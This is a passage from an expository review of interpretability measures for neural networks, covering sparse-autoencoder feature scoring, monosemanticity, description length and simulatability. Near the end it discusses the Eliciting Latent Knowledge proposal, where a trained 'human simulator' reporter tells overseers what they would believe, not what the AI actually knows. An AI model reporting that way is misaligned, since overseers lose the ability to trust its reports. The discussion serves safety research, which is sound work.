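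As a result, overly broad descriptions score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" gets a high score, although it also wrongly includes "bus stop" and "full stop". It covers every case in which the feature fires, and random passages seldom contain the word, so the test rarely exposes the mistake.

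Descriptions can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the examples that activated a feature most strongly were often concise and accurate about those examples but missed much of what else activated the feature. Sampling examples from the whole range of activation strengths gave better coverage but sometimes produced descriptions too vague to mean much.

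Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic problem in that a simple rule can score well without a description. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, stores passages cropped so that the strongest activation is usually on the middle token. In fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2, a rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on passages where the feature fires and on passages where it doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.) The website had not kept the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When the least certain marks were placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880.

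The original OpenAI data have a similar flaw, because they list each neuron's five top passages first. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages and nowhere else correlated with the real activations at 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

The language models don't appear to have relied on the middle-token rule, since they rarely followed it in the few fuzzing items where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also scored 49 features on passages cropped at random, using a commercial model called Jev, and got a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions do contain real information. But a score of 0.84 on its own is not evidence of a good description if a rule that ignores the description can beat it. Chen recommends reporting the result of the best such rule next to every score,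 which seems worth the small extra effort.

### Scoring without a written description

A low score may also mean that the language model wrote a bad description of a clear unit. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving out the description. The conference version, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*, appeared at ICLR in 2026.

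In the main test, a person or a language model sees five short passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it at all. The person or model tries to pick out the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The activating words are highlighted in the other four passages, so random words are highlighted in the intruder to avoid giving it away.

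Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% with the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, which suggests that a language model could take the place of a person, although these two people had designed the test. A much faster version, which uses a small model to measure how similar the passages are, agreed less well with the human scores.

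A person can pass the test by seeing that a passage doesn't belong, even if they can't say why or state what the unit does. Paulo and Belrose count this as understanding. This kind of understanding would help a person recognise when the unit should fire, but it would be harder to pass on to a colleague or write in a safety report.

The test is also fairly lenient towards polysemantic units. Suppose a unit fires equally often on cats and cars, and the person taking the test can recognise both but knows nothing else about the unit. Half the time, the four passages are all about one subject or split two and two, so the intruder is the only passage on its subject. The other half of the time, they split three to one, so two passages look out of place and the person has to guess between them. The unit would score 75%, which is better than the average feature in the experiment.

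Paulo and Belrose tested single meaning more directly, using five passages that all activated the same feature, one at a different strength from the rest. If a feature had one meaning and were simply on or off, nobody should be able to pick out the different passage better than chance. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked the odd one out 51% of the time. They conclude that most of these features are not both on-off and monosemantic. A feature's meaning may therefore depend on how strongly it fires, contrary to the premise that a unit has the same meaning at every strength.

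### What counts as one concept

All of these measures assume that someone can tell one concept from two. Feature splitting in SAEs shows how hard this is. A feature from a small dictionary reappears as several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. With a dictionary of 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, they found three. One fired mostly on the letters in base64 strings, another on the digits, and another on strings that encode ordinary text.

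Two people could disagree about whether the original feature was monosemantic even if both were right about when it fires. A programmer who saw its examples would say that it simply means base64, while someone who had seen the larger dictionary could say that it mixes three things.

More data can't settle whether a unit represents a single concept, because any set of inputs can be treated as one concept by giving it a name. "Cat face or car front" is a poor concept only because people have no use for it. Monosemanticity can still be a stand-in for human understanding, since the concepts that matter are those of the people who need to understand the model. But the claim that "90% of units are monosemantic" is incomplete without details of who judged the units and how finely they divided concepts.

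Automated measures of monosemanticity depend on the model used to compare inputs. For image models, one common score treats a feature as monosemantic if the images that activate it are similar according to a second network. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that this score depended strongly on the second network. It was highest with CLIP, which tends to rate any two images as fairly similar, and lowest with DINOv3, which doesn't. They propose a score that needs no second network and counts two images as similar if they activate many of the same SAE features. This score depends on the SAE being evaluated, so if the SAE's features group images strangely, the score would use those same groupings to measure similarity.

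*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that standard measures of SAE feature interpretability don't correlate with one another in vision models, which is unsurprising given how many possible observers there are.

A unit can also have a single meaning and still be misleading, because these measures test only whether the inputs that activate a feature belong together. They therefore miss feature absorption.

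### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata had helped make the original case for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

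The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. Its main estimate, from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2–4% are not yet understood.

These figures are far above the median neuron's score of 0 in 2023 and the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project found interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, tools and standard have all changed since then. Using poles instead of whole neurons makes some difference by itself. In the example with three features and two neurons, the second neuron responds to two unrelated features, but each of its poles responds to only one.

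Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on what counts as "one job". Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that grow offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows this history sees one job that expanded, while someone who sees only the final examples might count two. Knowing the history makes the neuron easier to remember and shows that the mixture isn't arbitrary, but anyone predicting when the neuron fires still has to learn the offshoots.

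Cammarata explains that the estimate depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what one views as "one thing", and warns against treating the figure as precise or optimising for it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the labels "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of a newer Qwen model. They classify neurons by what they compute instead.

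Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier work had mostly judged neurons by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes computer security with the Bible if judged by its inputs, but has a single function if judged by its output. An automated description of its inputs doesn't mention John.

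The two approaches give different answers because a neuron's input and output work differently. Its activation is a number calculated from all its inputs, and many unrelated contexts can make that number large. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that the neuron's output is always its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. A larger activation adds more of the vector and a negative one subtracts it, but the neuron can't add "John" in one context and "Paris" in another unless its vector contains both.

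The low rate of mixed outputs is partly a result of the architecture, which allows each neuron only one output vector. The finding is still informative, because that vector could easily have combined several unrelated concepts. It is also consistent with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

Whether a neuron's inputs or its effects matter more depends on what a person wants to know. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" helps explain an answer after the fact, but predicting the answer also requires knowing when the neuron will fire. Saying that it fires whenever "John" is likely to come next doesn't help with prediction, because using that description requires already knowing what the model is about to write. Paulo and colleagues had the same difficulty with a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. They found no simple description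 of the inputs that activate it. Bricken and colleagues asked that people be able to interpret both a feature's inputs and its effects, and that the two interpretations agree.

Judging a neuron by its outputs also depends on which concepts the observer chooses. The neuron is monosemantic if the concept is the name "John", but a historian might count two concepts, because the author of a Gospel and the namesake of a password cracker are different people.

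Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum user testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used in its two studies, and argues that researchers should judge a theory of neurons by its predictions in unfamiliar situations. The user suggests testing on gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model), and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

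The post contains no experiments, but the worry has precedent. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit's apparent meaning could change with the dataset used to find its top examples. A neuron that seems to have one function on ordinary web text might have another that never shows up there. This matters especially for oversight, because overseers most need neuron labels to be right when inputs are unusual, as with jailbreaks.

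## Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed code, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For an SAE, it depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on L0. The case for using it as a stand-in for understanding comes from Occam's razor. If two explanations account for the same facts equally well, the shorter one should be easier to follow and is less likely to contain anything arbitrary.

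### Two-part codes

An explanation can be short because it is wrong, so the standard measure also charges for mistakes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the idea to Jorma Rissanen, who introduced it in 1978. The total has two parts:

L(data) = L(explanation) + L(data | explanation)

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the explanation that gives the shortest total description of the data. The total is the length of the explanation plus the length of any further information that someone who has the explanation would need to recover the data exactly.

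Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and two people have the same text of 10,000 tokens. One wants to tell the other where the neuron fires. Sending a yes or no for every token takes 10,000 bits. Sending the explanation "it fires on the word 'the'" might take 100 bits, and if that is wrong on 50 tokens, listing their positions adds about 13.3 bits each, for a total of 764. A more careful 300-bit explanation with 20 exceptions would total 566. A 900-bit explanation with no exceptions would be worse than either.

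Prequential coding is an alternative in which the receiver learns from the data as they arrive, so the sender never transmits a model. This method is well suited to measuring how much a network learned during fine-tuning, but it doesn't produce an explanation that a person can read.

### An SAE as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend by transmitting the strengths of the active features on each token, along with the decoder, which the friend uses to rebuild the activations. They set a limit on the reconstruction error and look for the shortest message within it, rather than adding the error to the message's length.

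For each active feature, the sender has to state which one it is, which takes log₂ D bits if the dictionary has D entries, and how strong it is, which takes B bits. So the description length per token is at most about

DL = L0 (B + log₂ D)

Doubling L0 doubles the cost, whereas doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active feature.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of sending the activations of one layer of GPT-2, with 7 bits for each number. The first uses a publicly available SAE, the second sends the 768 raw activations, and the third uses a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token passage. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this dictionary would have 50,257¹²⁸ entries, and specifying one takes 1,999 bits.

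| Method | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible passage | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the last case. That is 7 × 1,999, so they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. With the terms added, the SAE still gives the shortest message, but its advantage over the giant lookup table shrinks from a factor of 10 to about 1.4, and the lookup table gives a shorter message than the raw activations.

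The comparison with raw activations also favors the SAE, because the SAE recovers only 93% of their variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this slightly unfair, but the effect could be large. If the 768 activation values were independent and normally distributed, sending them with a 7% squared error would take at least about 1.9 bits each, or roughly 1,470 bits in total. The SAE may still do better than that, since 1,405 bits is an upper bound, but most of the apparent saving probably comes from allowing errors.

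None of these totals includes the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out because the sender transmits the dictionary only once, so the bits it adds per token become negligible as the data grow. That is reasonable for an ordinary SAE, since a dictionary of 25,000 entries takes about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens.

Leaving the dictionary out of the description length is not reasonable when the dictionary grows with the data. Someone could give each of a billion tokens its own entry, and picking an entry would then take only 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE needs. But each entry takes 5,376 bits and serves only one token, so once the dictionary is counted, the scheme takes more bits than sending the raw activations.

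For a person, the one-off cost of learning even an ordinary dictionary is far from negligible.

### Where bits and sparsity disagree

A description with fewer active features doesn't always take fewer bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent. An SAE could have one feature for each concept, or it could add a third feature for "A and B together", so that the original two fire only when their concept appears alone.

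Suppose the sender codes each feature separately. A feature that is active with probability p then costs, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. The table shows the results when A and B are each present on 10% of inputs.

| How A and B occur | Features | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Independently | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
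| Together nine times out of ten | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Together nine times out of ten | A alone, B alone, both | 0.11 | 0.598 |

The third feature always lowers L0, because one feature replaces two whenever both concepts are present. It lowers the number of bits only if A and B occur together often enough, here in about a quarter of A's appearances. This seems close to what a person would want. A feature for "Hong Kong" is more useful than separate features for "Hong" and "Kong", but few people would want an extra feature for two topics that occasionally appear together by chance. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest using description length to decide when feature splitting is worthwhile.

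However, this result depends on coding each feature separately. A sender who used the relationships between features would need the same number of bits for either dictionary, because both carry the same information.

Feature absorption is another case in which the choice of code matters. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. If each feature is coded separately, a dictionary whose "animal" feature also fires on birds takes 0.755 bits per input. The absorbed version, whose "animal" feature is silent on birds, needs 0.573. Minimizing description length with this code would therefore favor absorption, just as optimizing for sparsity does.

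Ayonrinde and colleagues reverse this result with a code that first gives the state of "animal" and mentions "bird" only if an animal is present. The description then takes 0.569 bits. The dictionary that a person would probably prefer now has the shorter description, but by less than 1%, and only because the researchers built the hierarchy into the code.

They also tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of various sizes and sparsities to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. The features of the densest SAEs looked like dots and small fragments, while those of the sparsest looked like whole digits copied from the data. The SAE with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes, which several digits could share. This is encouraging because strokes are a natural way to divide up a digit, but the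 researchers judged the features by eye and didn't test whether other people could use them.

### Independent additivity

A compressed file is short, but nobody can read it, because the meaning of each part depends on the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. The explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

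e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

In their example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to "the big blue bouncy ball". If features didn't combine like this, a person would also have to learn how they interact, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs.

A short description doesn't guarantee this property and may conflict with it. A decoder that combined features in complicated ways might reproduce the same activations in fewer bits, but Ayonrinde and colleagues would still reject it.

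An ordinary SAE meets the requirement in one sense, because its decoder adds vectors together, but Hewitt's steering vectors show that the meanings of the decoder's vectors may not combine by addition.

### The choice of code

The main objection to description length is that it depends on the code used to write the description. In a drawing language with commands for moving and turning, a square takes a few instructions and a face takes many. If the language also has symbols for eyes, noses and mouths, the description of a face becomes short too.

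The usual reply appeals to the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a programming language U. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

This is because an interpreter lets a machine built for one language run programs written in the other. The constant is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, and it doesn't depend on x.

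A constant of 100,000 bits hardly matters for gigabytes of data, but explanations are much shorter. If two explanations take 300 and 500 bits in U, the theorem doesn't determine which is shorter in V. And if V stands for the concepts a person already has, the interpreter would have to contain much of what that person knows about the world, so the constant could easily be larger than any explanation a person would want to read.

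The SAE formula assigns the same log₂ D bits to every feature, whether it represents the Golden Gate Bridge or something that nobody can put into words. Even in a familiar code, a short description may not help understanding much, since some very short programs behave in ways that nobody can predict without running them.

Psychology experiments suggest that length does matter to people when the code suits them. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) showed people pictures of amoebas that differed in a few two-valued features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. A logical rule defined each "species". Participants saw all the examples and non-examples of a species for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified the amoebas one at a time.

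Feldman measured a rule's length by counting how often its shortest version mentions a feature. "Large and shaded, or large and unshaded" reduces to "large", so its length is 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" has no shorter version, so its length is 4. Across 41 types of rule and 215 participants, accuracy fell as length increased. The lengths also matched the order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had found in 1961 for six types of rule.

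People did better when the examples that fit the rule were the smaller group, even though a rule and its opposite have the same length. Length and this effect together explained only about half of the variance in accuracy. People may also prefer longer rules for other reasons, as the doctors mentioned earlier did.

In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) later found that description length accounted well for how people learn a wider range of categories, including irregular ones. Chater (2000) asked how far the original result would extend beyond logical rules in his commentary on the experiments, *The logic of human learning*. An equally important limit for interpretability is that Feldman built the rules from features people could already see and name. The experiments therefore support measuring length in human concepts, but an SAE's dictionary may contain quite different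 ones.

### Representation and interpretation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include the missing cost in their definition. They divide the description length of an explanation into two terms:

L = L_rep + L_int

The representation cost, L_rep, covers the parts of the model and the connections between them, and a computer can calculate it once a code is chosen. The interpretation cost, L_int, covers translating those parts into human concepts, so it depends on the person. The sum of the two is a proven upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

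Under what Gauderis and colleagues call the parsimony criterion, dividing a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in representing the model as it adds in interpreting the parts. A division that saves 200 bits of representation but adds 300 bits of interpretation makes the explanation worse.

They acknowledge that most recent work has reduced the representation cost, and that researchers have explored the interpretation cost much less. Gauderis and colleagues prove that it is safe to ignore the interpretation cost if, whenever the code gives one model a shorter representation than another, people also find that model at least as easy to interpret. The criterion then holds automatically.

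But a code with this property already ranks models the way people would. The theorem describes the property a good stand-in for understanding would need, and checking whether a given code has it would require the human tests that the stand-in was meant to replace.

Gauderis and colleagues base their hope that such codes exist on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The reasoning is that a successful model relies on regularities in the world, that people often use the same regularities to understand the world, and that compression removes most of the rest. Gauderis and colleagues propose building this hope into the code by giving shorter lengths to models that researchers expect to be interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. The result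 then depends on some of the same assumptions that description length was supposed to improve on.

They add that their theorem doesn't assume the conjecture, and that if the conjecture is false for some model, researchers will notice because they won't manage to compress the model. But researchers are sure to notice only if the code has the required property. With any other code, they could compress the model into parts that nobody understands.

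### Short descriptions of weights

Description length depends on what is being described as well as on the code. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for a short description of a network's weights instead of its activations. Their method divides the weights into components that add up to the original network, and looks for a division in which each component is simple and each input needs only a few of them.

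They measure simplicity by rank. A weight matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such pieces. With C components in total, the ideal description length for an input is

L = Σ (α · rank + log₂ C)

where the sum runs over the components that the input needs, and α is the number of bits used to state how much each rank-one piece contributes. This is nearly the SAE formula, with components in place of features.

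The researcher chooses α, which determines how finely the method divides the network. If α is 0, extra rank doesn't lengthen the description, so the shortest description has a single component containing the whole network. If α is very large, every component has rank one. Whether two pieces that are usually active together belong in the same component therefore depends on α.

Neither rank nor the number of active components is differentiable, so Braun and colleagues trained on smoother substitutes for both. They tested the method on three small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But it required a lot of computation and was very sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems and handled slightly larger models.

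A third version works on a small language model with 67 million parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents. The model uses about 10,000 of them, of which about 205 matter on any one token, on average. When a language model had to pick the intruder from a set of passages, the subcomponents scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored cases where a subcomponent was only slightly important. Feature splitting didn't seem to occur, since the number of subcomponents in use hardly changed when the researchers made eight times as many available.

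A short description would not have achieved this by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how to cheat by inventing a separate component for every input, each designed to reproduce the network's output on that input alone. Every input would then need only one component, but the components would amount to a giant lookup table made of weights and would reveal nothing about how the network works.

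To rule out the lookup table, researchers require the output to stay roughly the same when they remove any combination of the components an input supposedly doesn't need. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in some of the components meant for other inputs would ruin the output. As with independent additivity, researchers have to impose this requirement separately.

Their decomposition only partly meets the requirement. With random removals, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When an algorithm searched for the most harmful removals, the damage was moderate after 20 search steps, but after 160 the output was very different from the original model's.

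Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They found a subcomponent involved in completing emoticons and changed it so that the model would complete them with "o". The edit worked, which is evidence that they understood the subcomponent, although they had deliberately chosen an easy case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

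Bushnaq and colleagues also ask which description ought to be short. SAEs shorten the description of activations, and their own method shortens the description of the weights the model uses on an input. But researchers ultimately want to understand the computation, the series of steps that leads from input to output. A few simple weights could still interact in complicated ways, so they call the description length of the weights "merely a proxy measure". They say nobody yet has a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

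### Simplicity and honest reporting

Some proposals for getting an AI system to report what it knows also rely on a preference for short descriptions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the AI may know, but a person watching the video would notice nothing. The researchers want to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer.

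Two kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in training. The direct translator reports the information the AI has. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that, so its answers differ from the direct translator's only when the person would be mistaken.

A natural idea is to penalise complexity, in the hope that the direct translator is simpler. Neither reporter makes mistakes on the training data, so the second part of the two-part code has zero length for both, and the reporter with the shorter description has the shorter total code.

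Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that the shortest reporter could well be the human simulator. A direct translator has to convert the AI's concepts into human ones, and the conversion gets longer as the two sets of concepts grow further apart. A human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, which needn't get longer as the AI's concepts become stranger. The AI may already contain such a model if it has learned to predict people. A length penalty would then favour the reporter that outputs what people would have believed anyway.

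## Simulatability

Simulatability measures how well an observer can predict a model's output. It is the only one of the five stand-ins that tests an observer directly. Researchers can calculate sparsity or description length, for example, without checking whether anyone understands the model. The automated interpretability score applies the same idea as simulatability to a single unit, with a language model as the observer.

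### Stepping through the whole model

Under Lipton's strict definition, a model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the prediction. Language models are far too large to meet this definition. One with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so a person doing one per second without sleep would need about 250 years to produce one token.

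Lipton also noted that "simple enough to step through" could refer to the model's size or the length of its computation. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path can have over a million endpoints. A person can follow a single prediction in 20 steps but couldn't read the whole tree. SAEs have a similar distinction between dictionary size and L0. Following a short path may be enough to check one decision, but knowing what the model would do in general requires some grasp of the whole tree.

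Lipton left "reasonable time" undefined, but argued that human capacity is so limited that sensible thresholds would differ by only a few orders of magnitude. On this view, no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of inputs could be harder to step through than a small neural network.

People may still not understand a model that passes this test. For example, a clerk could do all the arithmetic of a small network correctly and still have no idea why it rejected a loan application.

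### Accuracy with and without an explanation

Most current research uses a looser, behavioural meaning. The observer has to predict the model's output but can do so in any way they like, and an explanation is good if it helps:

gain = Acc(with explanation) − Acc(without explanation)

Acc is the share of the model's outputs that the observer predicts correctly. If the model makes a mistake, the observer has to predict that mistake. Observers who already do well have little room to improve, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

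normalised gain = [Acc(with) − Acc(without)] / [1 − Acc(without)]

Going from 50% to 55% is a normalised gain of 10%, while going from 90% to 95% is one of 50%.

Forward simulation still means predicting the output for a given input, but counterfactual simulation has changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim described it as finding a change that would alter the output. Now the observer usually sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Hase and Bansal (2020) switched to prediction in *Evaluating Explainable AI* because it was easier to run at scale, although *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses the original task.

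The main argument for simulatability is that it measures what people learn about the model from an explanation, while ratings measure whether they like the explanation. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) describes it as one of the only tests on people that does this. Simulatability also avoids some problems with the other stand-ins, because nobody has to decide what counts as one concept or which code to use. It also requires explanations to be usable. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of its behaviour, but people can't easily predict anything from them.

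### Explanations that give away the answer

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question and gives the explanation "The answer is B." An observer who would have guessed the model's answer 60% of the time without the explanation now gets it every time. The observer's accuracy rises by 40 points, but the observer has learned nothing about why the model chose B.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage. They don't consider it a fault in itself, because ordinary explanations often do it. They estimate that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in tasks that involved judging how two sentences were logically related.

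To correct for leakage, they first check whether the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

LAS = ½ [gain(leaking) + gain(non-leaking)]

For example, suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. On those, the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, while on the other 10 it falls from 60% to 50%. The ordinary gain is 26 points, but the leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is 10, because it gives the 10 non-leaking explanations the same total weight as the 90 leaking ones.

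On the commonsense questions, correcting for leakage reversed the ranking of one model's explanations and human ones. The model's explanations let the observer predict its answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for explanations that people had written for human answers. But the model's leakage-adjusted score was −1.3, and the human score was 14.7. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations were most closely related to leakage, so asking people which explanations they preferred would not have exposed the problem.

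The formula only partly corrects for leakage. It limits how much leaking explanations count, but they still get credit for giving away the answer. If every explanation leaks, as in the "The answer is B" example, the score is undefined because there is no non-leaking group.

Counterfactual simulation tests observers on a different question from the one the model explained, which avoids the most direct kind of leakage. But a model often gives the same answer to both questions, so an observer can do well by repeating the first answer. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing changes to the input that altered the model's output half the time.

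### Predicting without understanding

An observer can also predict a model well by knowing the subject matter. If a model is right 95% of the time, an observer who knows all the right answers will predict it with 95% accuracy while knowing nothing about the model, and even a perfect explanation could add only 5 percentage points. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) similarly notes that it is hard to ensure people use the explanation instead of their knowledge of the world.

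Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so an observer who always predicted that the model would answer correctly would score only 50%. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use language models as observers and generate variations on a question, but keep only those where the observer and the model disagree on the answer. Both methods make the observer rely more on the explanation, but the test questions are no longer typical, because the model is wrong or surprising far more often than in normal use.

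An explanation can also improve predictions without describing what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation of its own answer with one written by a different family's model, which had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's internal workings. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

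That seems right, but the substitutes still achieved between 88% and 95% of the original gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could infer from the question and answer. This is fine for predicting the model, but an overseer looking for a hidden reason behind an answer needs the information that another model could not infer.

### Experiments with people

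Hase and Bansal ran the first experiments designed to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000.

They compared five kinds of explanation:

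- LIME lists the features that matter most near a given input, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule that is almost always enough to produce the same output.
- Prototype shows the most similar example the model has learned.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that changes the output.
- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

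Only two results were clearly positive. LIME improved accuracy on the census data by 11 points, from an average starting point of 71%, and Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, from 63%. Both results need some caution because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result this strong. The forward test also gave students a second look at the examples, so practice could account for some of the gain. But most margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits.

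In one case where the explanation failed, the model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help anyone predict that the output would change to negative.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. The Composite explanations were among the highest rated but had no clear effect on accuracy.

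Chen and colleagues extended counterfactual tests to the natural-language explanations that language models generate. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly was hard to find too, but it gave the opposite answer.

For each explanation, language models wrote follow-up questions, and trained crowd workers decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. On yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, GPT-4's actual answers matched the implied ones 81–84% of the time, and GPT-3.5's about 77%. This match rate, which Chen and colleagues call precision, was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations. Explanations written before the answer did no better overall than those written afterwards.

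The study didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped. It also left out follow-up questions that the explanation didn't settle, which made up about four in ten on StrategyQA. The models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but any study of this kind that lacks a baseline has the same limitation.

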